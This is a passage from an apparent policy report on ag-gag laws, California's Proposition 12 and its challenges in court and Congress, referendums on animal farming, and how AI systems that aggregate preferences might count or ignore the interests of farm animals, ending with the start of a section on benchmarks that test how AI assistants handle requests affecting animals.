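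The Tenth Circuit ruled against Kansas in August 2021. The Kansas law punished deception only when the person meant to damage the business, so it would not have applied to someone who lied to get in and write a flattering article. The judges concluded that the state was punishing a point of view. The Supreme Court declined to hear Kansas's appeal in April 2022. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit held that North Carolina could not apply its law to PETA's undercover newsgathering.

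Iowa lost several times too, but its legislature kept rewriting the laws. A federal judge struck down the 2012 law in January 2019, and by April the animal groups were suing over its replacement. The Eighth Circuit partly revived the 2012 law in August 2021. The court allowed the ban on entry by deception, because trespass is a legally recognised harm, but rejected the ban on lying in job applications as too broad. The judges noted that it could make it a crime for an applicant to exaggerate an exercise routine. The Ninth Circuit had ruled the opposite way on both points, though the job provision it considered required intent to harm.

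Iowa's replacement law was narrower. It covered only lies about facts that would reasonably lead a farm to refuse someone entry or a job, and only when the person intended to cause physical, economic or other injury. The Eighth Circuit upheld it on 8 January 2024. Judge Steven Colloton called it a permissible restriction on deliberate lies told to accomplish a recognised harm, according to ABA Journal's *Animal Legal Defense Fund fails to persuade 8th Circuit*. The same day, the court upheld the law on trespass with a camera, which it said had a "plainly legitimate sweep", according to Bloomberg Law's *Iowa ‘Ag-Gag’ Laws Deemed Constitutional by Eighth Circuit* (2024). The groups had challenged the camera law as a whole, so they could still challenge its use against particular conduct.

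They lost that argument on 23 April 2026 in *PETA v. Reynolds*. One of the plaintiffs, Iowa Citizens for Community Improvement, holds disruptive protests in places such as bank lobbies. Its members wanted to keep recording after an owner told them to leave but did not tell them to stop filming. According to Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Advocacy Group’s ‘Ag-Gag’ Law Challenge Rejected on Appeal* (2026), the Eighth Circuit left open whether the First Amendment protects trespassers' recordings. It assumed that some protection applied and used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. The court held that Iowa's law met this test because filming adds to the harm that a trespasser already does to property and privacy. The property-law blog inversecondemnation's *ca8 filming while trespassing is not protected by first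 amendment* (2026) explains with approval that owners also keep their right to exclude people after opening a building to the public.

That ruling concerned protesters, but it matters for farms because the law covers all private property. But a worker who got the job honestly and films before being told to leave is probably not trespassing. Colwell therefore advises animal groups to work with existing farm employees and to campaign for whistleblower protection.

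The same lie by an investigator can be constitutionally protected in Kansas and a crime in Iowa, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. The Animal Legal Defense Fund could have asked the Court to resolve it after the 2024 rulings but did not.

Australian restrictions also cover publication. New South Wales bans trespassers from installing hidden cameras and bans people from possessing or publishing the footage. Farm Transparency International, a group that publishes such footage, argued that the bans on possession and publication violated the freedom of political communication that Australian judges infer from the constitution. In *Farm Transparency International v New South Wales* (2022), the High Court upheld the publication ban by four votes to three for people who had taken part in the trespass. The case did not settle how far the ban could apply to a journalist uninvolved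 in the trespass. That question may matter a good deal, since a broadcaster reaches more people than an animal group's website.

### What the owners are protecting

Farmers have real privacy interests. Many live where they work, and someone who enters a barn at night may be a few metres from a family's bedroom. After the 2026 decision, Iowa's attorney general said in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Protecting Iowa Farmers* (2026) that farmers should be able to operate "without fear of trespassers". Employees have privacy interests too, because a hidden camera records them along with the animals. Owners also complain that campaigners publish only the worst few minutes of many hours of footage.

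Biosecurity is another concern, because visitors can carry diseases such as avian influenza or swine fever on their boots and clothing, and an outbreak can lead to the killing of every animal on the farm. This is a good argument against people who break in and skip the disinfectant, but it is much weaker against undercover employees, who shower and change boots like everyone else. Colwell reports that the federal trial court in Iowa accepted property rights as a serious interest but found the state's other justifications speculative.

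Ordinary trespass law already covers people who intrude on farms at night, so an ag-gag law mainly adds protection against the consequences of publicity. Owners may still feel wronged when an employee has deceived them, as most employers would. But only an owner who had agreed to open inspection could fairly say that nobody needed to lie to get in.

### Whether the laws reduced investigations

The Animal Legal Defense Fund says the Kansas law stifled undercover investigations for nearly three decades. That is plausible, since a group that plans to publish its footage cannot easily hide who made it. But the Fund made this claim while suing Kansas, when it needed to show that the law had deterred it. Measuring the effect would require comparing investigations before and after each law, in states with and without one. Investigators can also work in another state. If they film sow crates in Indiana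 because Iowa is too risky, viewers still learn what a sow crate is, but Iowa police get no evidence about Iowa farms. The laws may have reduced local prosecutions more than national publicity.

The evidence on trust is better. In *Awareness of ag-gag laws erodes trust in farmers and increases support for animal welfare regulations* (2016), Robbins, Franks and colleagues randomly assigned American adults to read about ag-gag laws or not. Those who read about them trusted farmers less and supported laws to protect farm animals more strongly. The effect held for meat-eaters as well as vegetarians and across the political spectrum. Attempts to hide what happens on farms can apparently increase demand for reform when people know about them. But most shoppers have probably never heard of ag-gag laws, and a law they don't know about would not produce this backlash.

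### Removing the power to reform

Even if the public sees the footage and votes for change, opponents can still ask a higher level of government to overturn the result.

California voters passed Proposition 12 in 2018 with 63% in favour. The law bans the sale of pork, veal and eggs from animals kept so tightly that they cannot lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn round. It requires at least 24 square feet for each breeding sow, compared with about 14 in a standard crate. The ban also covers products from other states. California imports nearly all of its pork, so a law that applied only to farms in the state would affect hardly any pigs.

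The National Pork Producers Council argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina, and that the Constitution leaves trade between states to Congress. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the challenge. The law treated farmers in California and other states alike, and the justices found no general rule that bars a state law because it affects business elsewhere. They disagreed about whether judges should weigh the law's burden on interstate trade against its benefits to Californians. Congress could still override the law.

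The industry therefore turned to Congress. The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from imposing such conditions on meat producers elsewhere, and in 2026 its supporters put almost the same text into section 12006 of the House farm bill. They point out that a farmer in Iowa cannot vote in California, and the pork council warns of a "disastrous patchwork of state laws" (Farm Journal's Pork, *Chairman Thompson's Farm Bill 2.0 Includes Federal Fix for Prop 12*, 2026). Dean Frazer, who raises pigs in Iowa and leads the state's producers' association, says he switched to crates because of problems he saw when sows lived in groups, and he expects many older farmers to quit if they have to convert (Smith, *Prop 12 battle continues as farm bill stalls again*, 2026).

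Opponents reply that no farmer has to sell to California. The Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign fact sheet, says over 45% of US pork already comes from farms without gestation crates, while California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, account for only 6% of the market. The pork council told the Supreme Court that California alone consumed about 13% of the country's pork. Proposition 12 does not cover processed products such as sausages, which may explain part of the difference.

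The law has also gained supporters in the industry. Moynihan (2026) reports in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who campaigns against the override, earns about 5% more for the pigs he sells in California. The fact sheet names two large pork companies that also oppose repeal. Frazer is probably right to predict that the premium would disappear if every producer converted, but farmers who have already paid for new barns would still have a reason to defend the rule.

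The House passed its bill, with section 12006, on 30 April 2026. The Senate's draft omitted the override, but John Boozman, the committee chairman, still expected Congress to get rid of Proposition 12 before the end of the year, according to Miller (2026), in *Daybreak Friday, June 26*. On 6 August the Senate Agriculture Committee rejected the draft by 11 votes to 10. The vote was on the whole bill, which failed because of a dispute over who pays for food stamps, as Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026) explains. Ag Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (2026) presented the vote as a defeat for the pork producers' amendment, but the bill did not contain the Save Our Bacon Act, according to ASPCA's *USA*, an animal charity's campaign page.

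The committee passed its version on 16 September, still without the override. Democrats then won both chambers in November, which gave Republicans until the end of the year to pass a bill on their own terms. Livestock rules were still in dispute on 4 December (Wyant, 2026, *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*). On 6 December the leaders of the two agriculture committees unveiled a compromise, which had not yet passed, according to Higham (2026) in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society of the United States, declared the Save Our Bacon Act defeated in *Major victory*. That suggests the compromise leaves the act out, but Congress still had to vote, and the industry can try again.

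The lawsuits over eggs use a different argument. In July 2025 the federal government sued California, claiming that a federal statute on egg inspection overrides the state's rules on how hens live. The 2023 ruling did not decide that question, because the pork case was about the Constitution's treatment of trade, not a conflict with a federal statute. Michigan's cage-free law is being challenged in a separate case. A win for one state does not settle the matter for the other, because the states are in different federal circuits and California's rules came partly from voters, while Michigan's came from its legislature. By the autumn of 2026 a judge had dismissed a Trump administration suit over cage-free eggs, according to Humane World for Animals' *Judge dismisses Trump administration’s lawsuit on cage-free eggs*.

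*Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives* (Millstein, 2026) points out that Proposition 12 has so far survived every attack. This was partly luck. The override was part of a large bill that stalled over food stamps, and a quicker deal on food stamps might have let it pass. Campaigners won the state laws one at a time over about 25 years, but a single act of Congress could cancel many of them. The ASPCA warns that the Save Our Bacon Act would also stop states from passing new ones.

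The food authority example shows why it is worse to lose both the information and the power to act. Suppose, as before, that exposés give a 2% yearly chance of reform and an independent route, here a province that can set stricter rules for the food sold there, adds 1%. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one reform is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%$$

If the authority hides its footage, the yearly chance falls to 1.1% and the twenty-year chance to about 20%. If parliament instead abolishes the province's power, the twenty-year chance is about 33%. If both happen, it is 2%.

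### What AI could change

Ag-gag laws only partly stopped people from exposing what happens on farms. Most states never had one, courts struck several down, and anyone could read, criticise and challenge the laws because they were public. People wrote and enforced all of these laws, so we can only infer how AI would change this. AI might give owners the same protection without any new law.

A farm can already search an applicant's name online, but few managers have time to do it thoroughly. Screening software could check every applicant against years of social media posts, donation records and photographs of protests. Suppose the 4,000 farms hire 10,000 workers a year, 20 of whom are investigators, and the software identifies 18 of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of everyone else. Two investigators would still be hired, and about 100 ordinary applicants would lose a job for something like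 sharing a video about pigs, without ever finding out why. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private farm that screened applicants this way would not face the challenge that defeated Idaho, though employment or data-protection law might still apply.

Control of sensor data would matter even more. Many farms use sensors to manage production, and the owner or the equipment supplier usually decides who sees the readings. Governments that collect farm data don't necessarily publish it either. Section 1619 of the 2008 US farm bill bars the Department of Agriculture from disclosing much of the information that farmers provide about their operations to take part in its programmes. In 2017 the department removed its inspection reports on laboratories, zoos and dog breeders from its website, and it restored them only after Congress ordered it to. Both decisions were public, so people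 could object to them. A long contract between a farmer and a sensor company may restrict disclosure in the same way, but nobody is likely to notice the clause.

Filtering is harder to detect. With ten cameras on each farm, the food authority would collect 960,000 hours of footage a day. A hundred inspectors who each watched eight hours would see less than 0.1% of it, so software has to choose what they see. If it flags only violations, no person will see lawful suffering, even though nobody decided to conceal it. A leaked memo can prove that an official buried a report, but a classifier's threshold leaves much less evidence to leak. The authority is a public body, though, so a court could order it to explain its filter, which would be harder with a private company.

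The same cameras could also reveal far more than undercover work ever has. An investigator who stays for three months sees about 500 hours of one farm, and only a farm that happened to be hiring. Suppose instead that the authority had to publish 500 hours a year, chosen at random from every camera on every farm. If a practice appears in 1% of hours, the chance that the sample misses it completely is

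$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

Random publication would therefore show the public what is normal, which is what people most need to know where the law permits any customary practice. It would also answer the owners' complaint about selective editing, and nobody would have to trespass or lie. It would be poor at finding rare abuse, because a beating that occurs in one hour out of 100,000 would almost certainly be missing. The authority would still need software that searches for violence and employees who can report it. Open data would let universities and animal groups run their own software on the same footage and find what another filter missed. They could also compare death rates and ammonia levels, which a hidden camera cannot measure, across all 4,000 farms.

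Since 2018, England has required slaughterhouses to film every area with live animals and keep the footage for 90 days. Official vets can watch it, but the public has no general right to. If the vets see something cruel but legal, they have no rule to enforce, and people who might object to the law never see the footage. Publishing the footage would not guarantee that people watch it. A live feed from 40,000 cameras may attract fewer viewers than one edited film with a narrator, so someone has to search the archive and tell people what is in it.

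### Questions about access

An assessor should try to answer these with documents and trial requests, because an operator's general assurance of transparency could mean almost anything.

- Can someone the farm has not approved get unedited footage, and how long does it take? File a request and see.
- Who chooses what human reviewers watch? Ask for a random sample of what the software did not flag, and have someone outside the authority look at it.
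- How long does the system keep recordings? Deletion after a week can have the same effect as a 24-hour reporting rule, because nobody can establish a pattern.
- What happens when a camera fails? If a farm can keep its licence through a month of blank footage, the cameras are in effect voluntary.
- Does hiring software reject people for their views or past activism, and would a rejected applicant find out?
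- May an employee copy evidence of a lawful but cruel practice and give it to a journalist? Whistleblower laws that cover only crimes would not protect that person.
- Which privacy and disease risks justify a refusal? Blurring workers' faces or delaying publication by a few days may deal with them without hiding the animals.
- Can a region, a city or a large buyer set a stricter standard than the national one, and who can take that power away?
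- Are the access rules themselves public? The people who challenged Idaho and Kansas at least had a statute to read.

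## Check how the system counts preferences

Suppose the food authority publishes its footage and many citizens watch it. Their reaction will change the rules only if the authority's method of counting preferences includes it. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) divides the design of such a count into three choices. *Standing* determines whose preferences or interests are counted. *Measurement* is how the system finds out what those individuals want, for example from votes, purchases or surveys. *Aggregation* is the rule that combines the results.

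The designers have to make these choices before the system starts. They could have it poll everyone on whether hens should have standing, but they would first have to decide who "everyone" is. Baum compares this with women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began when men voted for it. That history is partly encouraging, because an electorate that excluded women eventually admitted them. But hens, unlike those women, cannot argue with the voters or embarrass them in public.

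If only humans have standing, animals' interests count only through human preferences about animals. If citizens became half as concerned about hens, the hens' interests would count half as much, even though the hens would suffer just as much. Baum gives the example of farm robots. Robots that learned their values only from people could continue the abuse of livestock, and could make it worse if they replaced farmhands who felt some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to treat them better without producing less food, but they might also conclude that the animals should go free.

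### What the system measures

A person can seem to want different things depending on how a system learns her preferences. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would save fuel. Either way of driving could arguably reflect her true view.

Eggs raise the same problem, even for people whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a citizen would pay 25 units of money for a ban that gets 500 hens out of cages, and those hens supply 1,000 people. If she alone switches to cage-free eggs, she pays 10 units extra and frees half a hen, which is worth 0.025 units to her at the same rate. So it makes sense for her to vote for the ban and keep buying the cheaper eggs. A system that infers preferences from purchases would record her as content with cages.

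Surveys have their own weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe human preferences as layered, ranging from momentary wants to lasting values. A grocery order placed after work probably reflects the wants more than the values. Asking people directly gets closer to their values, but Kanwal and Tran point out that the question itself affects the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are identical. Similarly, the authority might get one answer if it asked whether eggs should stay affordable and another if it asked whether hens should live in cages.

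Asking more people does not fix this. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems that learn from observed human behaviour take on the biases of the sample, and that most of these biases do not shrink as developers collect more data. The food authority could measure the views of ten million citizens very precisely every week and still have no data from hens.

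### A cage ban in numbers

Now take 1,000 citizens of the invented country and a proposal to ban hen cages. The ban would cost each of them 10 units in dearer eggs. Of the 1,000, 300 value the ban at 25 units and 700 value it at nothing. The ban fails in a majority vote, because 700 people would pay for something they do not want. It also fails if the authority adds up everyone's gains and losses:

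$$300 \times 25 - 1{,}000 \times 10 = -2{,}500$$

Suppose the authority also gives standing to the 500 hens and estimates that leaving the cage is worth 6 units to each. That adds 3,000 units, so the total becomes +500 and the ban passes. If each hen's gain is worth $v$ units, the ban passes when $500v$ is more than 2,500, so the threshold is $v = 5$.

| What goes into the count | Total or vote | Does the ban pass? |
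|---|---|---|
| One vote per citizen | 300 to 700 | No |
| Citizens' gains and losses | −2,500 | No |
| Citizens, plus 500 hens at 4 units each | −500 | No |
| Citizens, plus 500 hens at 6 units each | +500 | Yes |
| One vote per citizen and one per hen, with a human proxy voting for the hens | 800 to 700 | Yes |

There is no agreed way to choose between 4 and 6. A researcher might get 6 by estimating that a person would value a comparable relief at 60 units and that a hen can feel about a tenth as much as a person. A colleague who accepts the 60 but thinks a twentieth is more likely would get 3, and the ban would fail. The two might still agree about everything the cameras show, from broken bones to hours spent standing on wire. Observing a hen's behaviour or scanning her brain would give only limited help, because the designers do not know what it is like to be a hen. Baum makes the same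 point about cows and frogs.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count animals directly, since whoever sets the weight largely decides the result. But leaving hens out gives them a weight of zero, which is just as disputable as 4 or 6 and much harder to notice. The authority could publish the threshold instead of a single answer. Citizens could then understand and debate whether a hen's release from a cage is worth at least half of what one person loses from the ban. For some practices, the threshold would be so low or so high that most disagreements about weights would not change the result.

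Adding up preferences also requires a common unit, but Baum notes that many people have values they refuse to trade off at all. A citizen who thinks cages are wrong may refuse to put a number on her objection. If the authority treated her preference as infinitely strong, she would decide the matter alone, unless another citizen held an equally absolute view about farmers' freedom. If it capped her preference at 25 units, it would misstate her view.

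### Rules hidden in training

An AI system can combine preferences without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so. Developers train many language models partly on human feedback. People say which of two answers they prefer, and a scoring model learns to predict their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when people disagree, this training works much like a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. The match is exact only in an idealised case with full data and no limits on the scores.

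The Borda count favours options that few people strongly dislike. Suppose 510 citizens want to keep the present cages, 300 want to ban cages and 190 want larger ones. The first two groups rank larger cages second, and the third ranks the ban second. Larger cages win with 1,190 points, ahead of 1,020 for the present cages and 790 for the ban, so the hens get an improvement that a simple majority vote would have denied them. Now suppose 510 citizens want the ban, 300 want to keep the present cages, and the 190 who want larger cages rank the present ones second. Larger cages would win again, by 1,190 points to 1,020 for the ban. The rule would therefore help hens while most citizens wanted to keep the present cages, but would deny them a ban once most citizens wanted one.

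The rule is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 510 citizens prefer a ban to the present cages and 490 prefer the cages. Then someone adds a third option, the same cages with slightly worse lighting, which everyone ranks just below the present ones. The ban now gets 1,020 points and the present cages get 1,490, so the ban loses even though nobody has changed their mind about hens. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for language models because they easily produce many versions of the same answer.

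If the food authority's assistants use such a model to summarise what citizens want, the summary may favour compromise before any official count begins. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that alignment methods often combine people's views only implicitly or indirectly. An assessor should therefore test the system on invented populations with known preferences and check which option wins after adding a duplicate.

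### Preferences about others

When a system counts only human preferences, animals depend on a kind of preference that some philosophers think should not count. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a fair count should include people's *personal preferences*, about what they themselves get, and leave out their *external preferences*, about what others get. For example, if people who never swim support building a town swimming pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer counts for more than one person. Likewise, members of a despised minority count for less than one person each if others want them to have less. In both cases, what someone gets depends on how much others like them.

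In the cage example, the 7,500 units in favour of the ban come from external preferences, because the 300 citizens who hold them want something for the hens. Excluding these preferences lowers the total from −2,500 to −10,000, which no longer reflects any concern for the hens.

But Dworkin's complaint about double counting assumes that each swimmer already counts once. In a human-only count, a hen does not count at all, so the concern of the 300 does not give her an unfair extra share. To apply his argument consistently, the authority could either give hens standing and leave out preferences about others, or keep those preferences as a poor substitute for standing. If it gave hens standing and also kept those preferences, as in the calculation that came to +500, the hens' interest would count once directly and again through their human supporters.

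Giving hens standing in this stricter way can make the ban harder to pass, so a fairer count does not necessarily produce a better result for the animals. With the hens at 6 units each and no external preferences, the total is 3,000 minus 10,000, and the threshold rises from 5 to 20 units per hen.

The line between the two kinds of preference is also blurry. Someone who can't enjoy an egg from a caged hen has a preference about both her own breakfast and how the hen is treated. Dworkin doubted that a democracy could separate the two kinds in practice, and he thought individual rights should protect people from decisions that would probably result from contempt for them. For hens, the equivalent would be a minimum standard of treatment that no weekly count of preferences could override.

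### Counting all the time

One reason to think continuous aggregation would freeze the treatment of animals is that people may answer without reconsidering the issue. Before a referendum, people have months of notice, newspapers cover the question and both sides have to make their case. Under a weekly count, a citizen might get a question about hens while ordering dinner and answer it as she did last week. Past choices can also influence new ones. Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preference had been weak. A count based on purchases would therefore partly measure the effect of earlier purchases. Officials could also use the latest figures to avoid a debate by arguing that the public had already been consulted.

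However, the ordinary routes are slow and give organised interests many chances to intervene. The European campaign against cages, for instance, is still waiting for the Commission's proposal. A farm lobby may need to persuade only a few committee members in a legislature, but it would have to persuade much of the public to influence a weekly count.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's combined values to change how an AI that follows them behaves. Both animal advocates and egg producers could do this, but producers usually have more money. A vote at least limits the period in which such spending can affect the result. With a weekly count, spending could affect the result all year, and AI assistants that influence what their users want could do the persuading themselves.

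### Votes in Switzerland, Denver and California

No country sets its farm rules by continuously aggregating people's preferences, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary votes and the polls before them. The most useful case is a Swiss proposal to abolish factory farming. According to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative*, the proposal would have put the dignity of farm animals into the constitution and required every farm to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, an organic label. The new rules would also have applied to imported food. The government expected higher costs and prices, and said the import rules would breach trade agreements. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt, according to Swissinfo.

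Public support fell quickly as the vote approached. The *1st SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (gfs.bern, 2022) showed that the proposal would have passed on 8 August. By the end of the month, opposition had clearly grown and taken the lead in another polling series, the farming newspaper Schweizer Bauer reported in *Massentierhaltungsinitiative* (2022). The *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal referendum of 25 September 2022* (Schena, 2022) showed that a narrow majority would have voted no on 4 September. On 25 September, about 63% voted no.

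Months of public attention did not help the animals in this case. gfs.bern's post-vote survey, *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022), found that most voters thought Swiss animal protection law was already strict enough and did not want to risk a further rise in meat prices during inflation. In August, many people may have been expressing a general wish for animals to live well, and by late September they had heard what it might cost. Or the opposition may have won because it was better funded. Philipp Ryf, who co-led the campaign, wrote in a post-mortem published by his colleague Naoki Peter that the opposition had far more resources. He also thought that the initiative had made too many demands at once and recruited credible farmers too late.

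A weekly count in early August would have approved the proposal, seven weeks before voters rejected it. That is some evidence against the idea that continuous counting always favours existing practice. But the same count would have dropped the proposal within a month, and farmers cannot build and demolish barns at that speed. The authority would need to require lasting support, and its way of doing so could bring the freeze back. Suppose that a stable majority favours a cage ban, but the news and people's moods push support below half in one week out of ten. If the ban needs a majority in 26 consecutive weeks, its chance of succeeding in a given half-year is

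$$0.9^{26} \approx 6\%$$

This assumes the weeks are independent. Averaging over the half-year would avoid most of the problem, because one bad week would no longer cancel the other 25.

A weekly count would also include people who do not vote. In the Swiss referendum, an estimated 40% of those aged 18 to 29 took part, compared with 70% of those aged 70 and over. According to Peter, 43% of voters in the younger group and 27% in the older group voted yes. Equal turnout would have raised the yes vote, though probably not to a majority, since even the youngest voters were mostly against.

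Ryf still saw benefits in the defeat. He wrote that the public had never discussed the lives of farm animals so widely, and that animal, farming and environmental groups had worked together for the first time. A poor result in a weekly count would be unlikely to produce such an alliance. But the referendum was slow, with the vote coming four years after the campaign launched the initiative in 2018.

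Denver voted in November 2024 on whether to ban slaughterhouses. The measure would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse, which was employee-owned, by January 2026 and eliminated 160 jobs, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Although it would have required the city to prioritise affected workers for retraining and employment help, it lost by about 64% to 36% in the unofficial count reported in Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*. A ban on selling new fur products was also losing that day, by 58% to 42%, according to Axios' *Election results* (2024). Fewer people buy fur than meat, so the effect on voters' own lives was probably not the only reason they rejected the slaughterhouse ban.

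California's voters, by contrast, approved Proposition 12, which left meat and eggs on sale. The Swiss proposal covered nearly everything about how farms keep animals, and Denver's measure would have closed a particular slaughterhouse. Voters may be willing to improve conditions on farms but unwilling to end an industry, though three votes in three places cannot establish that because existing laws and prices also differed.

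These cases suggest that what the food authority measures may matter more than how often it measures. Purchase data in California would have shown steady demand for the products that voters then banned. In Switzerland, quick survey answers would have shown support that disappeared once people considered the issue more closely.

### What people would want on reflection

If quick answers and habits are poor guides, the authority could try to work out what people would want if they thought carefully. The most ambitious version is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a future AI far more capable than people. The AI would pursue the wishes that humans would have if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be. Moret explains in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*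 that the AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind and apply those improvements to the model rather than to the person's brain. It would then act on the wishes that the improved models shared.

This could help animals without giving them standing. In the cage example, if reflection led another 100 citizens to support the ban, the 400 supporters would together value it at 10,000 units, which equals its cost. People who think indifference to hens comes from ignorance or habit should expect reflection to have at least that much effect.

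Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. Philosophers spend their lives reflecting and sometimes reach conclusions that most people find terrible. His example is David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to have children, a view that would end humanity if everyone acted on it. The designers would also have to decide whether the imagined people reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. Nobody can check the result, which is a further problem for a public authority. If the food authority announced that its citizens would approve of cages after a thousand years of thought, no citizen could prove it wrong.

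A more modest version would give a random sample of citizens several weekends to watch the footage, study the costs and hear experts from both sides, and then ask for their view, which can at least be observed. The Swiss campaign suggests that the result might disappoint animal advocates, although that campaign took place amid advertising and inflation, which are poor conditions for reflection.

### Including every sentient being

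Moret objects that Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates only human wishes. He compares this to an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Men might, after enough thought, care about women as much as about themselves, but women would be foolish to rely on that. Animals have even less reason to rely on humans, given how humans treat them now.

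Moret's alternative, *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition*, includes every being with more than a negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would model and improve the minds of hens and fish as well as those of people. Moret would include future beings only once they exist, because an AI that had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those wishes and ignore everyone else.

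Yudkowsky argued for leaving animals out because their wishes are so unlike ours that including them might produce results we would hate, and because it would be unfair to people who do not want animals to count. Moret replies to the first point that an improved predator, such as a wolf, might still want to hunt, but its prey's wish not to suffer would weigh heavily against this. On fairness, he appeals to the democratic principle that everyone a decision affects has a claim to have their interests represented, which would include animals.

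Moret is unsure whether anyone should attempt this in practice. A system with almost the right values could be worse than a less ambitious one. For example, it might create many digital minds because it valued them, then fail to detect that they were suffering. Trying to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

It is hard to say what a hen would want if she knew more and thought faster. A person changed in this way would still be recognisably a person, but a hen with that much understanding would tell us little about what hens want. Moret accepts that we have no idea what such extrapolated wishes would look like, and relies mainly on the expectation that any sentient being would want to avoid suffering. That expectation is reasonable, but a designer could include the wish to avoid suffering directly, without extrapolating anything. Slaughterhouses also kill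 about ten times as many land animals each year as there are people, so if each animal counted as much as a person, animals would decide most questions about farming. Giving animals less weight than people would require someone to decide how much less.

### Reading animals' interests from data

Soenke Ziesche's proposal in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) is closer to something the food authority could try. He suggests that AI systems learn what animals value from animal welfare science data. This data covers physical measures, such as stress hormones and body temperature, and behaviour, such as what animals work to get, what they avoid and, in some species, their facial expressions. He wants the systems to work from the raw data because the people who interpret it often have an interest in eating the animals.

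The authority's cameras and sensors already collect some of this data. The authority could find out, for instance, how hard a hen will work to reach a nest compared with food. This would show what matters most to her, which is much better than guessing. But it would not show how a nest for one hen compares with 10 units for one citizen, so the table would still lack that weight.

Ziesche also points out that animals sometimes want things that harm them, such as scratching a wound, so the system would have to overrule some of their preferences to protect their health. He adds that different species have conflicting interests, and that a system that had learned only to reduce suffering might painlessly kill every animal. He suggests guarding against that by giving weight to the animals' interest in staying alive. This safeguard would have large consequences for farmed animals, because an interest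 in staying alive counts against slaughter as well as cages.

### Replacing aggregated preferences

Several recent papers question whether to use aggregated human preferences at all. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that preferences often lead societies into trouble, and that people's choices tend to reproduce problems they say they want to escape. They propose a minimum standard that no preference can override, under which AI should aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. People's values could still differ above that minimum.

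None of the four requirements is about animals, so a competent, truthful and law-abiding system could run a cage farm very efficiently. The accuracy requirement could still matter a good deal, because many citizens may not know how hens live. The central dispute in the Swiss campaign was whether the existing law was strict enough, which is partly a factual question about what the law allows. A system that accurately described conditions on farms, even to people who would rather not hear about them, would change the preferences that the authority counts.

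Rodemann and colleagues want developers to train AI on explicit principles instead of observed behaviour. The food authority could then adopt a rule such as "avoid serious suffering in any animal" without waiting for citizens' purchases to imply it. But someone has to write the principle, and a small group of experts could impose its own values. Baum would answer that designers impose values anyway when they decide who has standing. That is true, but if the decision to count animals were written into a statute, citizens could at least see it and vote against it.

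Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues propose in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI should support "human and ecological flourishing", with many centres of oversight and users who define a good life for themselves. Whether this includes a hen's welfare depends on what "ecological" means. If the authority measured land, feed and emissions, cages might score well, because caged hens often need less feed for each egg. To protect hens, the target would have to include the welfare of individual animals. Even without such a target, having many centres of oversight could help, because if one province gave hens standing, the rest of the country could see the effect on egg prices.

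## Test what AI assistants do when a request affects animals

The food authority learns citizens' preferences through their AI assistants, so how an assistant handles an ordinary request can affect both what a citizen buys and how her preferences are counted. Suppose she asks her assistant to reorder eggs and says nothing about hens. The assistant may not connect the order with hens. It may connect them but see nothing wrong with cages. It may disapprove of cages but buy the cheapest eggs anyway. Or it may suggest cage-free eggs, then drop the suggestion as soon as she replies that everybody buys the cheap ones.

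An assessor therefore has to test four abilities separately: recognising that a request affects an animal, judging whether that matters, acting on the judgement, and holding to it when the user pushes back. A model can do well at one and badly at another. Since 2025, researchers have published several *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test cases for comparing models, that together cover all four. People who want AI to show more concern for animals built most of these benchmarks, and some of the scoring reflects that aim.

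### Recognising and judging

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models whether each of 1,003 short first-person statements was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. In one statement from this test set, called SpeciesismBench, a shopper praises the softness of a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. They classed statements about fur as wrong most often (49%) and statements about meat least often (28%), with hunting and leather in between.

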